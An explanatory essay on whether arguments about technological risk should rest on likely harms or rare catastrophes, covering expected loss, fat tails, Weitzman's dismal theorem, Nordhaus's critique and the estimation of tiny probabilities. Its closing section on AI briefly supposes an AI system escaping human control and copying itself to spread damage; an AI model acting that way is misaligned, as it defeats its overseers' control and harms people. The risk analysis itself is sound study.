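# Likely harms or rare catastrophes: what arguments about technological risk should rest on

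## What is the choice between likely harms and worst cases?

People who call for action on a technology's dangers usually argue either from likely harms or from a worst case. A likely-case argument starts from harms that are probable or that people already suffer, such as road deaths or fraud. A worst-case argument starts from an outcome so severe that it may deserve action even if it is improbable, such as a reactor meltdown or an engineered pandemic. Because money and attention are limited, the choice between these arguments often decides which danger a government works on. The choice has long been a problem in nuclear power and chemicals, and it now divides people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence.

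Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two programmes, which cost the same. The first would completely prevent harm A, which has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people. The second would completely prevent harm B, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million.

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its severity, measured here in deaths. For Harm A that is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 deaths, and for Harm B it is 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths. (If a harm can turn out in several ways, the expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity.) On this measure, the regulator should fund the programme against B, which prevents about eleven times as many expected deaths.

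That ranking depends mainly on B's probability. The two expected losses are equal when B's probability is 900 ÷ 10,000,000, or 9 in 100,000, and below that point A has the larger expected loss. A's probability matters far less, because even if A were certain, its expected loss would rise only from 900 to 1,000.

Engineers commonly use "risk" to mean the product of probability and severity, according to TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Risk* (2007) explains that this usage entered risk analysis through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 study of nuclear accidents, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick called it misleading. For them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences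 would be. Multiplying the last two answers loses information, because an unlikely disaster and a likely mishap can have the same product.

The regulator's case supports their argument. If B's probability were exactly 9 in 100,000, both harms would have an expected loss of 900 deaths, yet A would kill 1,000 people nine times out of ten, while B would almost always kill nobody. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted analysts to keep the whole distribution, which lists every possible outcome with its probability. They drew it as a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. For a regulator who faces both harms at their original probabilities, the curve gives about a 90% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of at least 10 million.

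The tail is the far end of that curve, where the rare, extreme outcomes lie. In this example, a tail event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening accounts for 10,000 of the 10,900 expected deaths, or about 92%. When rare, extreme outcomes largely determine the expected loss, this is called tail dominance. It is most likely to occur in fat-tailed distributions, where outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme.

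A regulator who follows the expected loss must also accept that the programme will probably prevent nothing, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 Harm B would never have occurred. Meanwhile, 1,000 people will very likely die of Harm A.

### Four contrasts that travel together

The regulator's two harms differ only in probability and severity. In real disputes, the harms people call likely also tend to be moderate, expected soon and already observed, while the unlikely ones tend to be extreme, far off and conjectured. The two kinds of harm therefore tend to differ in probability, severity, timing and evidence, and a speaker who establishes one of these differences can seem to have established all four.

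*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks "observable" AI risks such as job losses and bias above "speculative" ones. It describes superintelligence misalignment (a system far more capable than people that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as hypothetical, five to ten or more years away, "near-zero" and unobserved. Each of these is a separate claim that needs its own support. An event can be ten years away and still be probable, and a lack of precedent does not by itself make it improbable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, includes similar combinations of claims. Five speakers set AI takeover aside as speculative, distant or physically constrained compared with climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Others made narrower claims: two argued from the distant timeline, and two held that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom.

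Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, traced much of the confusion to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Writers used them to describe how advanced an AI system is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. The labels are ambiguous even when they refer only to time, because a system already in use can have effects that last for generations, for instance if biased algorithms entrench inequality.

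They also give an example of an argument that confuses how soon a harm might come with how likely it is. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the claim, made prominent by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such systems any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on their being close. The survey was about when superhuman AI might arrive, so it did little to settle how likely it was to threaten humanity's existence.

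The usual picture of AI risk ranges from likely, moderate harms to unlikely, extreme ones. Sætra and Danaher (2023) drew roughly this picture as an illustration in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. They rated bias as extremely likely but lower in impact, and extinction through runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact. They warned that a proper assessment could change either rating.

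Many dangers don't fit the pattern in which likely harms are mild and severe harms are rare. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), a public list of the most serious risks to the country, contains several. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over the next five years and malicious acts over the next two, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the figures for cyberattacks. For AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how probable various levels of harm were by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

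| Danger | Likely? | Soon? | Extreme? | Observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National power outage, UK | Low likelihood | Within five years | Catastrophic | Major outages in Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
| New pandemic, UK | 5–25% | Within five years | Catastrophic | COVID-19 |
| More extreme heat, UK | Probable | Over coming decades | Strain on water, energy, transport and health services | Summer 2025 was the warmest on record |
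| Cyberattack on water infrastructure, UK | 5–25% | Within two years | Moderate: up to 200 deaths | Reported attacks on the water sector |
| Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (panel mean) | By late 2030 | For example, over 1 million deaths | No catastrophe so far |

The power outage is near but unlikely, while extreme heat is likely but partly distant. The AI entry covers systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or cyber-offence. The experts placed it in the near future and at the extreme end, although nobody has seen such a catastrophe. With a probability of about one in five, it would hardly be rare, though AI experts dispute this. The same panel put false information, which people already live with, among the five risks with the highest expected severity.

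Words are a poor guide to how likely a harm is. In its guide, the UK government labels a likelihood of 5–25% "High", while Infosecurity Magazine calls the same range "highly unlikely".

### Catastrophic, existential and reasonable worst cases

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, but authors set the threshold differently. Saeri and colleagues, for example, counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. They concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that an expert rating a risk may have had only one of them in mind. By their standard, the regulator's Harm B is catastrophic, and Harm A is one level lower, "severe".

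An existential risk is narrower. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined it as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Damage short of extinction must therefore be permanent to count, and Harm B is not an existential risk even though it causes 10 million deaths. Bostrom noted in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, that a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A stable totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove does count, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes it among the existential risks from AI.

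Bostrom's reason for a separate category comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only extinction also prevents everything that later generations would have done. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will judge extinction to be far worse than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

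Emergency planners use a milder notion, the reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) stresses that it is not a forecast of what will probably happen. The British reasonable worst case for a pandemic assumes that half the population falls ill, and the one for river flooding assumes flooding that lasts two weeks in a large urban area.

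In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked for one "challenging yet plausible" scenario per risk, supported by intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, so that they could compare risks. Otherwise, they might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another in the register.

The drawback is that the register's grid doesn't distinguish between very low probabilities. Its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, so if the regulator placed Harm B on the grid, it would fall in the same box whether its probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The ranking of A and B reverses at 9 in 100,000, which is also inside that box, so the grid cannot show which side of that point B is on.

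### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The regulator's 90% and 1 in 1,000 are probably different kinds of number. Kaplan and Garrick called one kind a frequency and the other a probability. A frequency comes from repeated trials and is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. A probability, as they used the word, is a degree of belief, which many writers call a subjective probability.

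Kaplan and Garrick defined the second kind exactly, using a lottery basket that holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone draws a coupon blindfolded. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has that the number will be 632 or lower. That person can then use the same figure for anything they are equally confident about, such as the result of a horse race or an event that can happen only once. This number is subjective because it describes what somebody knows, but it need not be arbitrary. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in notes they quote, held that two idealised reasoners with the same knowledge must arrive at the same probability.

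Engineers regularly work with both kinds of estimate. An airline can use long records to infer how often a familiar part fails. For a new type of part, it has only the experts' estimate, which should be revised more often.

Harm A's 90% could easily be a frequency, if similar harms had struck in nine of the last ten years. Harm B's figure almost certainly has to come from models, analogies and judgment, because the regulator would need many thousands of years of records to measure an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 and distinguish it from 1 in 11,000, where the ranking reverses. Most figures about AI catastrophe also come from these sources. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies, and Bostrom says that the typical estimates of total existential risk this century, 10–20%, rely heavily on subjective judgment.

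### What each basis offers and what it costs

Arguments about likely harms can be checked against past cases. The AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. People can dispute which cases belong on such a list, count them again after a new rule takes effect, and find out they were wrong. When a problem has a record, somebody also knows how to start working on it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made this point when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot.

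However, records contain only what has happened so far. If Harm B had an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 99% chance that ten years of records contained no case of it. A regulator using only those records would not learn of the programme that prevents most of the expected deaths.

Worst-case arguments count losses from rare catastrophes, which can be enormous. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion future lives, so cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Such arguments depend heavily on a probability that almost no observation can correct, because people should expect a year without disaster whether the annual chance of one is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

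How a disaster would happen can be as hard to specify as how likely it is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what the hazard is. If AI helps somebody build a "supervirus", the direct hazard is the virus, and whether such a virus is feasible is a question for scientists outside AI. Benthall supports AI regulation, but he objects to raising alarm about "AI" in general without specifying the hazard. He argues that anyone serious about superviruses would also be calling for better public health institutions.

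Arguments from likely harms therefore tend to miss dangers that are real, which statisticians call a type II error, while arguments from worst cases tend to see dangers that are not there, a type I error. Science mostly guards against type I errors, which suits likely-case arguments, but practical decisions can call for the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where hardly anyone objects to delaying the flight because a needless delay does far less harm than a crash. There is less agreement when a chemical's toxicity tests are inconclusive, and people who accept all the same test results can still disagree about whether to restrict it.

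## When do rare events account for most of the expected harm?

Harm B accounts for most of the regulator's expected loss because it is 10,000 times as severe as Harm A and only 900 times less probable. Real dangers seldom come in just two sizes. Floods, wars and computer failures range from trivial to enormous, and the largest ones may account for nearly all of the expected loss or almost none of it, depending on how quickly probability falls as severity rises. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) describes this as a race in the tail of the distribution between falling probabilities and rising damages.

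### Thin tails and fat tails

Weitzman compared two probability curves for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. One was a normal distribution, or bell curve. The other was a Pareto distribution, in which probability falls as a fixed power of the warming. He set both to give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C.

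| Climate sensitivity above | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

Moderate outcomes alone give little reason to prefer one curve to the other, but the two curves' probabilities for more than 10°C differ by a factor of 20,000.

Weitzman calls a tail thin if its probabilities fall exponentially or faster. In a Pareto tail, doubling the size of an event always divides its probability by the same number. For his curve that number is about 8, as the rows for 6°C and 12°C show.

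### How much of the loss lies in the tail

The tail's share of the expected loss is easy to calculate for a Pareto distribution. Let m be the smallest possible loss and a the tail index, where a lower index means a fatter tail. The probability of a loss larger than x is (m/x)^a.

If a is above 1, the expected loss is m × a/(a − 1). Losses larger than x contribute m^a × x^(1 − a) × a/(a − 1) of it, so their share is (m/x)^(a − 1). The table applies these formulas to losses more than 1,000 times the minimum.

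| Tail index a | Expected loss | Chance of a loss above 1,000m | Share of expected loss from such losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11m | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 6m | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 3m | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 2m | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.5m | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Every row describes a fat-tailed distribution, but extreme losses matter a great deal in the top two rows and hardly at all in the bottom two. The largest 0.1% of losses make up more than half of the expected loss only if the index is below about 1.11.

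If we divide losses into bands, each ten times larger than the last (m to 10m, 10m to 100m, and so on), the index determines how much each band adds to the expected loss. With an index of 3, each band adds only 1% as much as the band before it, so nearly all of the expected loss comes from the first band. With an index of 1.2, each band adds 63% as much as the one before. With an index of 1, every band adds the same amount, and because there are infinitely many bands, the expected loss is infinite. Below 1, each band adds more than the last.

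Past losses can be misleading when the index is low. If it is 1.2, there is a 78% chance that a record of 1,000 losses contains none above 1,000m. The average of such a record leaves out the losses that make up a quarter of the true expectation.

A fat tail is also not necessary for rare events to account for most of the expected harm. The regulator's two harms have a fixed maximum, so their distribution is thin-tailed by Weitzman's definition, but Harm B still accounts for most of the expected harm.

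The tail index of a physical quantity can also differ from that of the harm it causes. The formula in Weitzman's 2011 lecture slides, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives his warming curve an index of about 3. If losses grew with the square of warming, their index would be 1.5, and if they grew with the cube, it would be about 1. But if damages are mild enough, even a fat tail of temperatures makes little difference to policy. Weitzman pointed out that a standard economic damage formula, extended to 10°C of warming, gives a loss of only 19% of world output, which is equivalent to lowering annual growth from 2% to 1.9% over two centuries.

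### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the index has been a known number. Weitzman's best-known result, the "dismal theorem" of *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns people who have to learn the shape of the distribution from limited data.

The model calculates how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit to people about two centuries from now. The amount depends on marginal utility, the welfare gained from a little more consumption, which is higher for people who have less. The coefficient of risk aversion determines how steeply marginal utility rises as consumption falls. Weitzman thought a coefficient of 2 was plausible. At that value, marginal utility quadruples when consumption halves, and at 1% of today's consumption it is 10,000 times as high as today. Since nobody knows how rich future people will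 be, the model averages marginal utility over every level of consumption they might have.

If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, extreme poverty is so improbable that the average harm stays finite, and ordinary cost-benefit formulas work.

In practice, people have to estimate the bell curve's width from limited data. Weitzman began with a prior (a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data) that favours no particular scale, and updated it using Bayes' rule. Averaging the bell curves of every width that remains possible produces a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but it always stays fat because extreme events are so rare that no finite record can rule out the wider curves.

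Far out in this tail, the probability of a collapse falls only as a power of its size on the logarithmic scale, while marginal utility rises exponentially with that size. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so average marginal utility is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up any amount of their own consumption for one certain unit of future consumption.

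Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He removed it from the model by setting a floor under consumption, which he derived from the value a society places on avoiding catastrophe. He modelled that value on the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. A value of 100 means that a society would pay about 1% of its consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of its own end. Individuals value their own lives at roughly this rate, and Weitzman presumed that the figure for a civilisation would be much higher. Strictly, the theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as this value does.

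The answer is now finite, but it depends heavily on a number nobody knows. Under the formula, a society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe if that number is 1,000, but only about 33% if it is 100.

### The climate figures of 2009

To show that the theorem might matter in practice, Weitzman assumed that doubling greenhouse gases would have a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

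Weitzman started from 22 studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2007, which he read as giving a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. He added the carbon that warming might release, for instance from thawing permafrost. The formula for sensitivity is 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g), where g measures the strength of feedbacks that amplify warming. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to g = 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the extra carbon raises g to about 0.90, which raises the sensitivity to 11.5°C. The same addition raises a sensitivity of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results down to 10°C and 20°C.

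Climate scientists have since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. In 2007 the IPCC called 2–4.5°C likely and could not exclude substantially higher values. In 2021 it called 2.5–4°C likely and 2–5°C very likely (a probability of at least 90%). If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, there is a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman's reading of the earlier studies had given a 5% chance of more than 7°C. The new range revises only his starting point, because it leaves out the slow release of carbon that he added afterwards.

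A high sensitivity would also take a long time to show its full effect. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, explained that the time the climate needs to adjust grows with the square of the sensitivity. In his simple model, warming by any given date therefore has an upper limit, even if sensitivity has none. Millner did not think this refuted the theorem, because consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature. Under the usual assumptions about utility, any chance of that, however small, makes the result infinite again.

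### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built one of the most widely used economic models of climate change, thought Weitzman had proved less than he claimed. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he sorted problems into three classes according to what happens as an analyst considers ever rarer events. His example is a rule on how close to an earthquake fault people may build. Suppose planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years leads to a minimum distance of 100 metres, and the analyst then repeats the exercise for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on.

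- Tail irrelevance: the distance hardly changes.
- Weak tail dominance: the distance grows considerably but eventually settles.
- Strong tail dominance: the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, so there is no best rule.

The dismal theorem describes strong tail dominance. Nordhaus used a simplified model to argue that the theorem needs more than a fat tail. In his model, the probability density of a consumption level c shrinks as c^k when c approaches zero, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is finite if risk aversion is below 1 + k. It is therefore finite when risk aversion is 2 and k is 1.5, but infinite when risk aversion is 3.5 and k is 1. Weitzman's result is more extreme because he put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail of consumption itself fatter than any Pareto tail.

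Nordhaus also objected to a utility function that treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under that function, the world should pay whether the probability of a collision is 1 in 10 billion or has a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

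To see how fat the tail of economic disasters is, Nordhaus examined declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For declines of more than 15%, he estimated a Pareto index between 3.7 and 4.5. In a Pareto model of such declines, expected marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion is at least as high as the index, and Nordhaus considered that much risk aversion unusual. His evidence is weaker for declines of more than 70%. He estimated their index at 2.36, give or take 0.75, so it could be lower than the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman used. The data also come from countries that could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

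### When a tail changes the decision

Nordhaus pointed out that the dismal theorem does not include policies. The tail of a loss distribution matters to a decision only if some available action changes it. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, for example, they are irrelevant to the choice of policy even if they account for most of the expected loss.

The regulator should fund the programme against Harm B because it prevents B completely. If the programme removed less than 9% of the risk from B, it would prevent fewer than 900 expected deaths, and the regulator should fund the programme against A instead, even though B would still account for most of the expected loss.

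Other critics observed that the infinity in Weitzman's model applies only to the first tiny transfer to the future. Once people have set aside a definite amount, future consumption cannot fall to zero, and the best amount to set aside is less than everything they have. Millner replied that this assumes the transfer is certain to arrive, whereas climate policy can only make catastrophe less probable. He therefore extended the theorem to policies that thin the tail. If a modest policy leaves the expected loss infinite and a stronger one makes it finite, the theorem implies a minimum level of effort. If the expected loss is infinite under every policy, no level of spending short of everything satisfies the usual condition for a best policy.

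### How much depends on the cut-off

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that real societies would not pay an infinite amount. An analyst can make the amount finite by cutting off the tail or limiting how bad the worst outcome is, but the result then depends on where the cut or limit is set, and nobody has good evidence about that. He compared the dispute to two experts who disagree about whether a homeowner needs fire insurance. If both seem equally credible, the owner should not toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance could cost far more than buying it needlessly.

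Nordhaus had suggested that people could correct course once they learned that warming was worse than expected. Weitzman doubted that they would learn in time. By his figures, about 35% of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the atmosphere after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000.

Millner considers the objection to the utility function the strongest of the criticisms. He tried a function in which the worst outcome is very bad but not infinitely bad. One parameter controls how bad it is, and raising that parameter from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the parameter made little difference. The function also makes policy choices insensitive to sufficiently improbable events. The disagreement between Weitzman and Nordhaus is therefore partly ethical, because climate data cannot show how bad the end of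 a civilisation would be compared with the loss of half its income.

Estimates that cap losses look more like cases of weak tail dominance. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reports a calculation by the economist Simon Dietz, who capped losses at 99% of consumption. With emissions unchecked and a low discount rate, Dietz put the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $445, with a 5% chance of less than $21 and a 5% chance of more than $1,862. The US government had used the same climate model to estimate about $43, although it discounted the future more heavily and assumed lower emissions. Dietz's result still depended on the discount rate, although Weitzman had expected the tail to matter much more than the rate.

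The economist John Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributed around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail of extremely unlikely outcomes. According to Quiggin, the IPCC calls an event "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5% or less, a range that includes most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes.

Nordhaus accepted that tail events sometimes matter enormously. In the published version of his critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he found no universal rule for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies.

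### Wars and pandemics

Wars and pandemics have a much longer record than global warming, and the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb used it to estimate the tails of the death tolls. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016) covers wars of the last 2,000 years, and *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020) covers epidemics of the last 2,500. In both, the estimated tail index was below 1, which would make the expected number of deaths infinite.

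An expected death toll cannot be infinite, because no war or disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore adjusted their method to cap deaths at the world's population. The expected death toll of a large war was then finite, but considerably higher than the average for the wars in the record.

The average of past events is a poor guide to expected harm here. If deaths per event follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.6, cut off at 8 billion, about 60% of the expected deaths come from events that kill at least 800 million people. No war or epidemic on record has killed that many, so most of the expected loss has to be extrapolated.

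The extrapolation is open to challenge because few events are large enough to reveal the shape of a tail. The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the epidemic data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2021) and found that a Pareto tail was compatible with them, but that other distributions could explain them equally well. Data simulated from a lognormal distribution, for example, looked just like the real record. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail and always has a finite mean. Corral did not count the lognormal tail as fat, although Weitzman did, and Nordhaus noted that "fat tail" has no generally accepted definition.

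Even if the Pareto shape is correct, a small sample leaves the index very uncertain. The standard error of the usual estimate is the index divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 large events and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.7. If the index is 0.7, the expected loss is infinite. If it is 1.7, losses above 1,000 times the minimum make up only about 1% of the expected loss. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 550 events. Historical death tolls are also often rough guesses, which adds to the uncertainty.

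### What would show whether AI losses are fat-tailed?

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes comparable to extreme climate change. He suggested that each might need its own estimate of how much probability lies in the extreme tail. Astronomers can base such an estimate for asteroids on known orbits and past collisions, but there is much less evidence for AI.

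The AI Incident Database is a start, but estimating the tail requires the size of each loss as well as the number of cases. Researchers would have to measure losses in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, and find out how many large ones never became public. The data would also have to come from systems similar to those in use now. If newer systems can do things that older ones could not, losses from the older systems may be of little use for estimating the current tail.

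A larger difficulty is that small and large losses may have different causes. An index fitted to losses from AI-assisted fraud might help an insurer predict the largest fraud of the next decade, but it would not help predict an AI system's escape from human control unless the same process causes both.

Researchers would also need to know how an AI failure spreads. If thousands of organisations suffer separate faults, their combined loss will be fairly predictable. If they all rely on the same model, one fault could harm all of them at once, and a system that can copy itself could spread the damage further. Uncertainty about how much the damage multiplies could fatten the tail of the loss distribution, as uncertainty about feedbacks does for warming. What stops the spread would matter just as much, because when the tail index is below 1, the maximum loss largely determines the expected loss.

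Large losses could account for most of the expected harm from AI even if the distribution of harm has a thin tail. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a roughly one-in-five chance of catastrophe, which would probably be high enough for large losses to do so.

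## Can small probabilities be estimated well enough to act on?

The regulator should fund the programme against Harm B only if B's probability is above 9 in 100,000. An estimate of such a small probability usually comes from a calculation or judgment. Either can be wrong, and even a slight chance of error matters a great deal when the estimate is tiny.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that readers should not simply adopt this figure, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A stands for "the argument is sound", the probability a reader needs is:

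P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. The report gives only P(X | A).

In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument. The report's own figure adds only another billionth, so the reader should put the total probability at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

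The chance of a mistake in the calculation would hardly change an estimate of 10%, but it can reverse a decision that depends on a very low estimate. If engineers calculated that Harm B had a probability of 1 in a million, its expected loss would be 10 deaths, and the regulator would fund the programme against Harm A. But if the regulator sees a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1% chance of B in that case, B's probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the regulator would narrowly favour the programme against B.

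To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cited an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Even hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1–2% of the time.

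Mistakes can enter through the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

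One objection is that an error in a risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues replied that an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. They also considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

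The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, because there is usually no evidence for estimating it. A mistake in an argument for safety does not make a disaster likely. If the reader in the example put P(X | not A) at one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, and the report's figure would be nearly right.

### Black holes and space shuttles

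Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A safety analysis by physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

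That analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The safety case did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could observe a planet's destruction from that planet. They corrected for this and arrived at a lower estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion per year.

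The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN started up in 2008, changed several times, as Johnson (2017) recounted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. The next year, a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned new work.

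In the resulting paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that black holes would decay almost immediately. If they didn't, known physics implied that the black holes could not shed their electric charge, which they would have to do for cosmic rays to have produced them harmlessly in the past. If that was wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

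Ord and colleagues approved of this structure because a disaster would require every argument to fail. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But arguments that rely on the same physics are not fully independent. The people who assessed them were not fully independent either, since, according to Johnson, all five members of CERN's safety group worked in CERN's theory division.

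Ord and colleagues then asked what someone must believe to consider the collider safe enough. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it. Since a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time, its probability would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without an argument. But 0.15% is only the highest probability the collider's defenders could accept, and a physicist who already found the disaster scenarios far-fetched could easily believe the probability was lower.

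NASA's managers gave a much lower estimate of the space shuttle's risk than its engineers did. After *Challenger* exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, management told the investigating commission that it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA engineers for the commission, and they put the risk at about 1 in 100 (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

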